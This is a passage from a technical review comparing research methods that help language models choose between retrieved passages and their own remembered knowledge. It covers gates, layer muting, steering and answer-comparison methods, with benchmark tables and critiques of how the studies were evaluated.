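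### Results for each kind of passage

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the test questions. "No gate" applies the edit at full strength to every input, which is ordinary ReFT. "No gate loss" keeps the gate but trains it only through the answers. The short and long columns refer to passage length.

| Method | Contradictory, short | Contradictory, long | Unhelpful, random | Unhelpful, related | Known, correct passage | Unknown, correct short | Unknown, correct long |
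|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 34.6% | 25.3% | 53.1% | 44.6% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 41.8% | 36.0% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| LoRA | 31.7% | 27.4% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 97.7% | 95.5% | 89.8% |
| No gate | 60.4% | 45.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 94.1% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| No gate loss | 41.1% | 36.5% | 72.3% | 68.1% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Grft | 60.9% | 61.2% | 73.2% | 68.9% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
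| Grft with re-query | 82.5% | 88.2% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The unmodified model could answer all of the known questions without help, but a single random passage about something else cut its accuracy to 53%. Grft recovers much of that lost accuracy, with almost no loss when the passage is correct.

Most of the repair comes from the edit. On short contradictions and both kinds of unhelpful passage, the version without a gate does about as well as the full method. The gate matters mainly for correct passages, where applying the edit every time would lower accuracy by five to nine points, though it also adds 16 points on long contradictory passages. Training the gate directly matters too. When it learned only from the answers, accuracy on short contradictions fell to 41%, well below the result with no gate, presumably because the gate stayed partly closed when it should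 have opened.

Zeng and colleagues also report that the gate's average value is above 0.7 for contradictory passages, close to 1 for unhelpful ones and below 0.3 for correct ones. These averages differ in the right direction, but they don't show how often the gate is wrong. An average of 0.7 could mean that the gate is at 0.7 every time, or that it opens fully on seven contradictions out of ten and stays closed on the other three. The results include no AUROC or miss rate for the gate, so it is hard to compare with detectors that report them.

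LoRA learned little from the same data, even though it had more than 50 times as many parameters to adjust. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples are too few to teach a model new behaviour by changing its weights. Better settings might also have helped LoRA. Grft is not the only method to get strong results from such a small edit. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* treats the four-direction form of ReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer a model's behaviour.

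### What re-querying shows about the model's own answer

Re-querying is an optional second step. If Grft's output contains a note that the passage is contradictory or unhelpful, the system asks the original model the same question without the passage. It then uses that answer to replace the one after the words "Based on what I know".

The step works very well in these tests, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. The original model had already answered every known question correctly three times out of three, so asking it again nearly always gives the right answer. Accuracy after re-querying therefore roughly measures how often Grft flags the passage. By that measure, it recognises about 98% of unhelpful passages. It does less well on contradictions, where 12% to 18% of the final answers are wrong, probably because in most of those cases the output never mentioned a contradiction.

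The last two rows of the table show a second kind of failure. Grft flags nearly all the unhelpful passages, but without re-querying it still answers between 27% and 31% of those questions wrongly. The model writes that the passage does not help, then writes "Based on what I know", and then gives a different answer from the one it gives when no passage is present. The passage still affects the answer, so readers can't rely on that phrase to mean that the answer comes from the model's memory. Removing the passage and asking again is more reliable, but it requires a second model call and makes Grft similar to methods that compare answers with and without retrieval, such as Astute RAG, which scored lower on contradictions.

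### How to score an output that gives two answers

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy for Grft's two-answer outputs without giving a rule for scoring them.

In the contradictory examples, the passage is always wrong, so an output in the trained format can contain the correct answer only in the half that comes from memory. Re-querying changes only that half, and it raises the score by more than 20 points. The score therefore seems to count an output as correct if the right answer appears in it, whatever else it includes, so an output that names both California and Harding County would pass.

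On that reading, the 61% on contradictory passages measures how often the user sees the right answer, usually next to a wrong one, rather than how often the system chose the right answer. The comparison with LoRA is still fair, because LoRA was trained on the same two-answer outputs, but the comparison with the unmodified model is less fair, because that model normally gives only one answer.

An open disagreement may be the most useful result for a person reading the screen, but it is less useful to software that needs a single value. For that software, someone must add a rule that picks a side, which is the decision a gate is supposed to make. A rule that always picks memory would keep the 61%, because memory is always right in this test, but one that always picks the passage would turn nearly every flagged conflict into an error.

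Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. One sample output reports a conflict over the film *Flightplan*, which is a thriller according to the model's internal knowledge and an action film according to the passage, but a film can be both. A user who saw many such warnings might stop reading them.

### Where to intervene, and how little data is enough

Grft's main results come from an edit at layer 7 of Llama-2's 32 layers. When the researchers tried other layers, edits before about the 15th worked best, and later ones helped much less with bad passages. They attribute this to the model storing facts in its middle layers, so an edit has to come early enough to affect what the model recalls.

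That fits poorly with the evidence on detection. In the 2024 experiments, classifiers on the first few layers did poorly on all four checks, and the best layers for judging a passage were in the middle of the network. In the 2026 work on conflicts, the signal was also clearest in the middle to late layers. Grft's gate reads the same layer that its edit changes, so it has to act before that signal is strongest.

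The tension is sharper for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the other model in the study, because Zeng and colleagues placed the module at layer 0, where the model has done very little to relate the passage to what it knows. The module still raised accuracy on contradictory passages from about 27% to 52–54%, and on unhelpful ones from 40–52% to 66–71%. The results don't distinguish between two possible explanations. The edit may change how later layers process the input, so that the model itself compares the passage with what it knows in those layers, or the gate may respond to surface features of the artificial passages.

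Grft needs little training data. Its performance was already stable with 60 known and 60 unknown questions, and training on 20 of each still improved on the unmodified model. These tests drew their training and test questions from the same dataset, but Grft also kept a good part of its advantage on questions from other datasets.

All these experiments gave the model one passage at a time. A typical RAG system supplies several, and they may disagree. Grft's labels do not cover a prompt in which one passage confirms the model's memory, another contradicts it and a third is irrelevant.

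### Three other modules: CARE, TCR and ReFilter

Other researchers have applied the same idea at different points in the model. Choi and colleagues built CARE, which rewrites the passage into a form that signals how far to trust it. *Seeing through the Conflict* introduces TCR, which gives the model three scores along with the text. *ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) weights the retrieved text token by token. All three methods leave the answering model frozen.

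| Module | What it reads | What it changes | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grft | The hidden state at one layer | The same hidden state | 400 examples |
| CARE | The question and the passage | Replaces the passage with 16 vectors | 2 million Wikipedia passages, then Natural Questions |
| TCR | Two similarity scores and an estimate of whether the model can answer | Adds vectors at the start of the input | Statements built from Wikidata facts |
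| ReFilter | A vector for each retrieved token, and the model's current state | Adds a summary of the text to a late hidden state | 150,000 general examples, or one dataset's training questions |

CARE's reader is a copy of the answering model with a LoRA adapter. It takes in the question, the passage and 16 extra tokens. Its hidden states at those tokens become a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that the answering model, which stays frozen, receives instead of the passage. The reader first learns to encode a passage in these vectors well enough for the frozen model to reconstruct it, then learns when to reduce the passage's influence. In this second stage, it trains on a passage that contains the answer if the frozen model can't answer the question from memory, and on a related passage that lacks the answer if it can. Choi and colleagues call the latter case a conflict, but such a passage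 is usually unhelpful rather than false.

With Mistral-7B, CARE raised the average score over five datasets from 0.436 for ordinary RAG to 0.458, a gain of 2.2 points. The reported gain of 5.0% is relative. Both kinds of training passage were necessary. A reader trained only on unhelpful passages learned to disregard nearly everything and corrected only 7% of the answers the model got wrong from memory, compared with 29% for the full method.

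The same experiments give the best argument for keeping the model frozen. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral itself on the same data, it scored 0.469 on Natural Questions, against CARE's 0.447. But on TruthfulQA, where the questions invite common misconceptions and need longer answers, one of its scores fell to 0.102, while CARE's was 0.279. So fine-tuning can teach a model to handle bad passages with enough data, but the model may get worse at tasks outside that data.

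TCR computes its three scores mostly outside the answering model. Two encoders turn text into vectors, one trained to capture the topic of a statement and the other to capture whether two statements agree on the facts. The third score estimates whether the model can answer the question unaided. A small network converts the scores into a vector, which TCR places before the prompt along with 20 trained tokens. In total, TCR adds about 21 million parameters, about 570 times as many as Grft.

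On a test set also built from Wikidata facts, TCR detected conflicts with an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.779 for prompting. It is less clear what TCR detects in use. Its formula for factual consistency compares the passage with the question, but "What is Sacramento the capital of?" makes no claim that a passage could contradict. Neither similarity score draws on the model's memory. Only the estimate of answerability does, and it strongly influences the outcome. The model replaced its own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time when that estimate was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. TCR therefore has the same problem with confident errors as the gates that run before retrieval.

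One of the paper's headline results also needs caution. According to the abstract, TCR reduces the rate at which misleading passages override correct answers by 29.3 points. The corresponding measure in the results table is labelled "lower is better", but with Llama-3-8B it is 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for plain prompting. Either the label is reversed or TCR made the problem worse.

ReFilter adds retrieved text to the model's hidden state instead of putting it in the prompt. A separate encoder turns each retrieved token into a vector, and a sigmoid gate uses that vector and the model's current hidden state to give the token a weight between 0 and 1. The module multiplies this weight by a second one, learned for the token's position in the list of results. It then sums the weighted vectors, normalises the sum, and adds it to the hidden state in one of the last layers. ReFilter can add outside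 information this late, whereas Grft has to act early to change what the model recalls.

Chen and colleagues trained the gate using only the correct answers, without labeling passages as good or bad. A small penalty on the gate's average value discourages it from letting everything through. With Llama-3-8B, ReFilter's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, averaged 35.09 across four question sets. Ordinary RAG scored 30.32, and the best rival method, which turns passages into small changes to the model's weights, scored 32.65.

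The gate contributed little to this improvement. When the researchers removed it from a smaller model, the average score fell by only 0.81 points, and scores rose on two of the four datasets. Removing the "token mask" lowered the average by 3.03 points. If that mask is the set of position weights, which are the same for every question, then much of the benefit comes from a fixed preference for certain places in the search results rather than from judging the text. The robustness tests also don't establish whether the module can handle false passages. To simulate bad retrieval, Chen and colleagues replaced one-third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with unrelated material from medical Wikipedia articles, which is much easier to recognise than a fluent passage on the right subject with the wrong answer.

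## The view that retrieved text should normally win

Grft trains a model to object when a passage contradicts its memory. Other researchers want the model to follow the passage, because people usually add retrieval when they don't want answers to come from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model trained before that final will still name Argentina as champion. An operator can add a report of the final to the collection, but that won't help if the model ignores it.

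Retrieved text is also easier to check than a fact stored in a model's billions of weights, because a reader can open the passage behind an answer. The operator chooses the collection, often because it holds material that the model never saw in training, such as a company's current price list. On this view, the error to prevent is an answer that contradicts an accurate passage. Researchers call such an answer "unfaithful". The word describes only how the answer relates to the passage, so a false answer counts as faithful if it matches a false passage.

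Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, collected cases where a model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. They asked a model the questions in six datasets five times each, without a passage, and kept the 32,463 questions on which at least three of the five answers agreed. Two other language models then compared the majority answer with an accurate passage, and both found a conflict on 8,155 questions (25%). The share was 70% on NewsQA, where crowd workers wrote the questions about particular news articles, and 12% on TriviaQA, which covers general trivia.

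### UniKnow's rule for conflicts

Kim and colleagues set a fixed rule that if the passage contains an answer, the model should give that answer, whether or not it has one of its own.

The rule is hardest to enforce when the model already has an answer. In tests with Llama 3 8B, when the passage conflicted with the model's own answer, the most common error for every method was answering from memory. This was true even of COIECD, a decoding method designed for conflicts, which raises the probability of words that the passage supports. The error was much rarer when the model had no answer of its own.

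Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to follow the rule. They took 1,000 questions, half known and half unknown, and paired each with four passages: the original, a version with a different answer, a random passage, and a related passage without the answer. The resulting models had the best average score over the four combinations of known or unknown question and helpful or unhelpful passage. When the researchers used more copies of the original passages instead of the versions with different answers, the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 12% to 30%, while the share of correct ones fell only from 69% to 67%. The model trained on all four kinds of passage mostly answered "unknown" in place of those extra wrong answers.

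### ParamMute switches off part of the model's memory

ParamMute weakens the source that competes with the passage. It targets the feed-forward layers, the presumed store of facts, which alternate with the attention layers in a language model. For an input *x*, each layer's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

FFN(*x*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub> **v**<sub>j</sub>

Each **v**<sub>j</sub> is one stored vector, and *a*<sub>j</sub> is the weight that the current input gives it. A unit counts as active if its weight is above zero. For each layer, the researchers computed the share of active units, averaged over the words of an answer, and compared unfaithful answers with faithful ones:

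Δ*R* = (average active share in unfaithful answers) − (average active share in faithful answers)

In most layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was close to zero, but a group of layers in the middle and later part was consistently more active in unfaithful answers. Larger models from the Llama and Qwen families had the same pattern, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. ParamMute picks the eight layers with the largest Δ*R* and multiplies their weights by a factor *λ*. The best value was 0, which switches those layers off for every question.

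The answers came from asking the model without a passage, and the passages were accurate, so the unfaithful answers were also wrong and the faithful ones right. The extra activity could therefore partly be a mark of wrong answers in general. Changing *λ* gives better evidence. Lowering it made the unfaithful answers less probable, and raising it to 1.25 made them more probable. The effect on faithful answers is unclear, because the paper's appendix describes a small improvement in one place and a small loss in another.

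After switching off the layers, Huang and colleagues train a small added module with two losses. The first rewards the correct answer *y* given the question *q* and passage *c*. The second applies a penalty unless the passage makes that answer more probable by a set margin *γ*:

*L* = max(0, *γ* − log *P*(*y* | *q*, *c*) + log *P*(*y* | *q*))

The model can reduce this loss by making better use of the passage or by becoming worse at answering without it. Training evidently did some of both. The final model gave the correct answers a very low probability when it had no passage.

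The table shows averages over the six datasets, using only questions where the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right. The columns do not add up to 100% because some answers matched neither source.

| Version | Answer matches the passage | Answer matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training, all layers on | 69.5% | 7.0% |
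| ParamMute (both) | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Training, with random layers off | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Training the model and switching off the layers each achieve most of the improvement on their own. In a trained model, switching off the layers doesn't make it follow the passage more often, though it does repeat its old answer slightly less. Choosing the layers at random makes the result only about two points worse.

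Switching off ten layers instead of eight made the model much worse at using the passage, so these layers evidently do more than store facts. ParamMute also applies the same setting to every question, so it isn't a gate that makes a decision for each one. A model with weakened memory would be at a disadvantage if the retriever returned the sentence about the Great Wall, but the tests didn't cover such cases because every question came with a passage that contained the answer.

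### SPARK sets the strength of memory for each input

Several of the same researchers later replaced the fixed switch with an adjustable one. Li and colleagues first posted the method in June 2026 under the name SHIFT, and the revised version of November calls it SPARK. Each feed-forward layer has its own scaling factor, which depends on the current hidden state *h*. In simplified form, layer *ℓ* computes

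*h*′ = *h* + *α*<sub>ℓ</sub> · FFN<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*), where *α*<sub>ℓ</sub> = 2σ(**w**<sub>ℓ</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

The factor therefore lies between 0 and 2. All the weights start at zero, so every factor is exactly 1 and the model is unchanged when training begins.

Apart from the 2, this is the formula for Grft's gate, and each layer has its own copy. Llama-3.1-8B therefore has 32 gates of 4,097 parameters each, or about 131,000 in total. The abstract gives the added parameters as 0.01% of the model, but the detailed figures are smaller, from 0.0016% for this model to 0.0048% for the smallest one tested. The model's own weights stay frozen.

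SPARK learns by reinforcement learning. For each question and passage, the model writes four answers, and each receives the reward

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> + *R*<sub>faithful</sub>

The format reward is 1 for an answer inside the required tags, 0.5 for correct tags with no answer, and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, ignoring differences such as capitalization, and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with those of the other three. If two answers score 2 and two score 1, training adjusts the gates to make the first two more likely. Two small penalties keep the model's output close to the original model's and the gates' weights close to zero.

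Despite its name, the faithfulness reward favours the passage only when the model's own answer is wrong. Li and colleagues ask the model each question five times without a passage and take an answer given at least three times as its belief. If the belief is wrong, they supply a passage with the correct answer and reward the model for following it. If the belief is right, they supply a related passage that lacks the answer and reward the model for keeping its belief. Examples where the belief is right make up 47% of the training examples for Qwen3-1.7B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

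The main tests use the six datasets that Huang and colleagues drew on, with each question's original passage. Scores are F1.

| Model | Ordinary RAG | Best rival method | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.0 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.9 |

Much of the smaller model's large gain has little to do with choosing between sources. On the three datasets that Li and colleagues used to test each component, ordinary RAG averaged 59.9 and SPARK averaged 69.1. A version trained with only the format reward averaged 65.2, so learning to put an answer in the tags accounts for over half of the improvement.

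Freezing the model did protect its other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.2 points with SPARK and up to 5.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

A breakdown by type of conflict gives a clearer idea of what the gates learned. These are average F1 scores over the six datasets for Qwen3-8B:

| Case | Unmodified model | SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right, passage right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
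| Memory right, passage lacks the answer | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Li and colleagues present SPARK as a way to stop memory from interfering with retrieved evidence. For this model, however, it did not improve results when memory was wrong and the passage was right. Nearly all the benefit came from keeping correct memories when the passage did not help.

The training data may explain this. The passage contained the correct answer when the model's memory was wrong and lacked it when the memory was right. A gate could therefore earn the reward by detecting whether a passage answers the question, without judging which of two competing answers is true. In one published example, the question is who won Mexico's presidential election in 2000, and the passage describes how Congress blocked Fox's reforms after the transfer of power. The passage counts as conflicting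 because it doesn't contain the full name "Vicente Fox", but it supports the model's memory. A gate that had learned this shortcut would let through a sentence that names Harding County, because the sentence does answer the question about Sacramento.

SPARK's gates give only a moderate signal for distinguishing even the two kinds of case in its own data. A classifier that reads the factors from all layers of Qwen3-8B tells the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.707.

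### Pushing a model towards copying or recall

ParamMute and SPARK act on whole layers. Other researchers have found that steering, which adds a single vector to the hidden state, can also change which source a model uses.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built such a vector from pairs of sentences that mention the same wrong answer. For the question of which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, one sentence places it in the Americas, though it is in Antarctica. The other mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states in the two conditions, over 7,642 examples:

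**v** = mean(*h* | irrelevant sentence) − mean(*h* | relevant sentence)

The researchers then replace *h* with *h* + *α***v** at one layer. A positive *α* makes the model treat the passage as irrelevant and recall its own answer, while a negative *α* makes it copy from the passage.

Farahani and colleagues could induce copying by adding the vector at a strength of −3, at any of three places in the input, with little effect on fluency. Restoring recall took a strength of +30 and made the text noticeably less fluent. It also worked only when they added the vector at the words of the wrong answer inside the passage. They explain that intervening at the end of the prompt is too late because the model is already relying on the passage by then. This would seriously hinder a defence, because a running system has no record of which words are wrong.

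"Easier" here refers to the force needed and the side effects, not the success rate. On PopQA, steering towards recall brought back the true answer in up to 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B, while steering towards copying peaked at 34%. The prompt also favoured copying from the start, because it told the models to copy an answer from the passage if there was one. All three models had one or two billion parameters.

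Larger models do not clearly show the same asymmetry. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They computed a vector by taking the average hidden state for questions alone and subtracting the average for the same questions after a contradictory passage. They added this vector at the last word of the prompt, in the layer where the two averages differed most in direction. The table shows results on NQ-Swap, a set of real passages in which another name replaces the correct answer.

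| Model | Gives the remembered answer | Steered towards memory | Gives the passage's answer | Steered towards the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

Three of the four models moved further towards memory than towards the passage, and the same three did so on a second dataset. Steering at the end of the prompt, which failed to restore recall in the small models, worked here. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether model size is the reason.

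Lou and colleagues also tested a vector learned from these simple conflicts on CRAG, a realistic RAG benchmark whose retrieved pages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant. Steering towards the passage raised scores by 1 to 2.5 points. When the prompt contained no contradictory passage, the models answered every test question correctly without steering, but the same steering lowered their accuracy by 8 to 15 points, depending on the dataset. An operator would therefore need a gate to decide when to apply the steering.

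Steering can be even more selective. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, here about 131,000 per layer. Earlier methods adjusted dozens of these features in each layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* and found that adjusting some single features worked better than adjusting the whole group. Their method looks for features that many others activate, and it needed only eight to make this model follow the passage.

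### What decides the outcome when nobody intervenes

An operator who wants the passage to win also needs to know how often it already does. *Memory vs. Context?* measures this in 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The basic prompt makes a false claim and then asks about it, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The main test has 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets cover subjects such as athletes and company founders.

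On average, the models gave the remembered answer about a quarter of the time. Larger models did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is partly because small models know less. Several of them could not say who wrote any of the books in the test, even without a false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give.

Facts about well-known countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but fame made no difference for the two largest Qwen3 models. The effect of further training after the initial stage also varied. It reduced reliance on memory by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

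Presentation could matter more than any of this. Replacing the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to accept it. In the Pythia models, which the researchers tested for repetition, stating the false claim twice was enough to make models of every size prefer it 85–97% of the time. The form of the question had the largest effect. With the question-and-answer prompt above, Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred it in 95% of cases. (The abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but the detailed results give 95.)

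So a model's tendency to trust memory or context is not fixed, and a designer cannot measure it once and then correct it. The results also weaken the claim that models mainly need encouragement to follow what they read, because a short false statement was already enough to make many of these models follow it.

### Who is responsible for false passages?

The main objection to this view is that rewarding a module for following its passage does not train it to resist a misleading one. The experiments can't resolve this objection, because most of them use false passages and count the false answer as correct.

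Kim and colleagues, for instance, assume the text is accurate, but they create conflicts by replacing the original answer in a passage with a different one invented by a language model. "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" was the theme from *Mahogany*, but the altered passage has *Topaz* instead, and they count *Topaz* as the correct answer.

| Work | Passages in the conflict tests | Answer that counts as a success |
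|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Real passages with an invented answer | The invented answer |
| Huang and colleagues | Accurate passages; false ones in the ConFiQA benchmark | The passage's answer in both |
| Li and colleagues | Related passages without the answer; false ones in ConFiQA | The remembered answer in the first, the passage's in the second |
| Farahani and colleagues | Invented sentences containing a false answer | The true or the false answer, depending on the direction of steering |
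| Lou and colleagues | Passages with a substituted answer; false evidence in the RGB benchmark | Either answer in the first, the passage's in the second |
| Zhang and colleagues | Passages with a substituted answer | The substituted answer |
| *Memory vs. Context?* | False statements | Neither; it measures which one the model prefers |

On the simplest part of ConFiQA, where the passages are false, ParamMute raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 26% to 81%. Huang and colleagues report this as a gain in faithfulness. From a security point of view, it also means that misleading text changed the answer about three times as often.

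Such tests are a reasonable choice because researchers need thousands of conflicts, and facts that changed after a model's training are slow to collect. An invented answer can stand in for an update because both contradict what the model learned. But if the model can't tell an update from a falsehood, a high score means that it will accept both. The steering experiments also succeed in making models favour memory, but the researchers choose the direction, so the model does not have to judge which source is right.

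Defenders of the view reply that another part of the system should check facts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of accurate text may be too strong in practice, since quality depends on the document collection and the retrieval system. They treat verifying retrieved text as a related but separate field of research. This separation is sensible for a company that searches only its own reviewed manuals. It works less well on the open web, because an ordinary retriever rates a sentence about Sacramento and Harding County as good a match for the question as one about Sacramento and California.

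The rule helps only if the passage is right more often than the model's memory when the two disagree, and their accuracy in those cases can differ greatly from their overall accuracy. If memory is right on 90% of questions and the passage on 95%, with independent errors, then in 1,000 questions only the passage is right on 95 and only memory is right on 45, so following the passage is better. If memory improves to 96% while the passages stay the same, those numbers become 38 and 48, and the rule picks the wrong source more often than the right one. The result also depends on the subject. Memory is nearly useless for last month's football results, so the model should almost always follow the passage there, but a passage that contradicts a capable model about the capital of Poland is probably wrong.

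## The view that the answers with and without retrieval should be compared

A gate that runs before the search has to predict whether retrieved text will help. A system can avoid that prediction by answering the question twice, once from memory and once with the passages, and then choosing between the answers. The gate can base this choice on the passages, both answers, and the probability the model assigns to each answer with and without the text. These probabilities come from the frozen model, so the gate needs no training.

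The answer from memory is worth keeping because a model often abandons it after reading something false. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 each abandoned more than half of their correct answers when all the retrieved text was wrong. The prompt alone can also keep a model from using its memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, though it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different instruction.

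A model that knows more can still be less robust to corrupted retrieved text. In *RAGStress* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 when answering from memory, but about 45 points lower on robustness to corruption.

### How TrustMargin scores two answers

Xu and colleagues, who developed TrustMargin, call the two candidates the direct answer and the RAG answer. The system feeds each finished answer back to the model and records the average log-probability of its tokens. It does this under three prompts:

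- *ℓ*<sub>Q</sub>: the question alone
- *ℓ*<sub>QP</sub>: the question and the passages
- *ℓ*<sub>P</sub>: the passages alone

The prior margin compares the two answers before the model has read anything:

*M*<sub>prior</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>Q</sub>(RAG answer) − *ℓ*<sub>Q</sub>(direct answer)

This value is usually negative because the model chose the direct answer under that same prompt. A strongly negative value means the RAG answer looks implausible from memory.

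The binding margin measures how much the passages support each answer as a reply to this particular question:

*M*<sub>bind</sub> = [*ℓ*<sub>QP</sub>(RAG answer) − *ℓ*<sub>P</sub>(RAG answer)] − [*ℓ*<sub>QP</sub>(direct answer) − *ℓ*<sub>P</sub>(direct answer)]

Subtracting *ℓ*<sub>P</sub> corrects for repetition. A page that mentions Harding County ten times makes "Harding County" a probable phrase regardless of the question. If adding the question makes the phrase even more probable, the page probably connects the phrase to the question.

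The gate adds the margins, giving the second one half weight, and returns the RAG answer only if

*M*<sub>prior</sub> + 0.5 · *M*<sub>bind</sub> > −1.5

Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Prompt | RAG answer | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Question and passages | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Passages alone | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The prior margin is −2.0, so the average token of the RAG answer is about one-seventh as probable from memory as that of the direct answer. Adding the question raises the RAG answer's score by 1.0 and lowers the direct answer's by 0.2, so the binding margin is 1.2. The total is −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4, just above the threshold, and the gate accepts the RAG answer. If the binding margin were 0.9, the total would be −1.55 and the gate would keep the direct answer.

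The threshold of −1.5 makes it easier for the RAG answer to be chosen than a threshold of zero would, although Xu and colleagues describe it as conservative. Some allowance is necessary because the prior margin nearly always favours the direct answer.

### How much of the possible gain it captures

Xu and colleagues tested three Llama models on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on CWQA, a set of complex web questions. A keyword retriever supplied 20 Wikipedia passages for each question. The table gives average F1 scores. "Perfect choice" is an oracle that uses the correct answer to always pick the better of the two candidates. The oracle gap is the difference in F1 between perfect choice and the better fixed policy (always direct or always RAG).

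| Model | Always direct | Always RAG | Best rival method | TrustMargin | Perfect choice | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 37.3 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 42.2 | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 42.6 | 50.2 | 41% |

The method from *Decide Then Retrieve* was the best alternative to TrustMargin in each comparison, and it had slightly more exact matches than TrustMargin with the smallest model. With the largest model, retrieval helped on one question set and hurt on the other, and TrustMargin did better on both sets than always retrieving or never retrieving.

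Much of the gap remains because the gate often picks the worse answer. It chose the RAG answer in 67–78% of the cases where that answer was better, but kept the direct answer in only 60–66% of the cases where the direct answer was better. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

Most of the method's benefit comes from the prior margin, which checks how plausible the retrieved answer was to the model before it read the text. In the ablations, removing the prior margin lowered F1 by 1.8, 5.1 and 3.6 points for the three models, from smallest to largest, while removing the binding margin lowered it by 0.5, 1.3 and 2.2. With the 3B model, a gate that used only the binding margin would have scored about 30.5, worse than ignoring retrieval altogether.

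To test robustness, Xu and colleagues replaced some of the 20 passages with random ones. When they replaced many of them, the gate chose the RAG answer less often, as it should. But the test did not cover persuasive false passages. A random passage gives the model no reason to prefer any answer to the question, so it should add little to the binding margin. A false passage that names Sacramento as the capital of Harding County supports an answer to exactly this question, so it should produce a high binding margin. The scores in the worked example could come from such a passage as easily as from a genuine correction.

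### CK-PLUG makes the comparison token by token

TrustMargin has to accept or reject a whole answer, whereas CK-PLUG, from Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Parameters vs. Context*, intervenes while the model is generating one. At each token, it computes one prediction with the passage and one without, then compares their entropy. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates.

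confidence gain = *H*<sub>without</sub> − *H*<sub>with</sub>

If the gain is positive, the passage has made the model more certain, and CK-PLUG leaves the token alone. If it is negative, CK-PLUG treats the token as a point of conflict and gives each candidate a new score:

score = *α* · log *p*<sub>without</sub> + (1 − *α*) · log(*p*<sub>with</sub> / *p*<sub>without</sub>)

The ratio isolates what the passage added. At *α* = 1 the ranking depends only on the model's memory, and at *α* = 0 it depends only on the passage's contribution. At *α* = 0.5 the two memory terms cancel, so the candidates rank in the same order as in ordinary RAG.

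Bi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions with false passages. Among answers that matched either the model's memory or the passage, the share from memory rose from 10% to 72% as *α* increased from 0 to 1, compared with 44% for ordinary RAG. Restricting the change to conflicting tokens mattered, because applying *α* = 0 to every token reduced the share of outputs containing either answer from 82% to 54%.

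An operator who sets *α* by hand has already decided which source to trust. CK-PLUG can also set it automatically:

*α* = *H*<sub>with</sub> / (*H*<sub>with</sub> + *H*<sub>without</sub>)

If the entropy is 1.0 without the passage and 1.5 with it, *α* is 0.6. Because CK-PLUG acts only when the passage has raised the entropy, this formula always gives a value above 0.5. The automatic version can therefore shift the prediction of a token only towards memory, so it can't help when a model favours outdated memory over the passage. It beat ordinary RAG in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, usually by less than two points.

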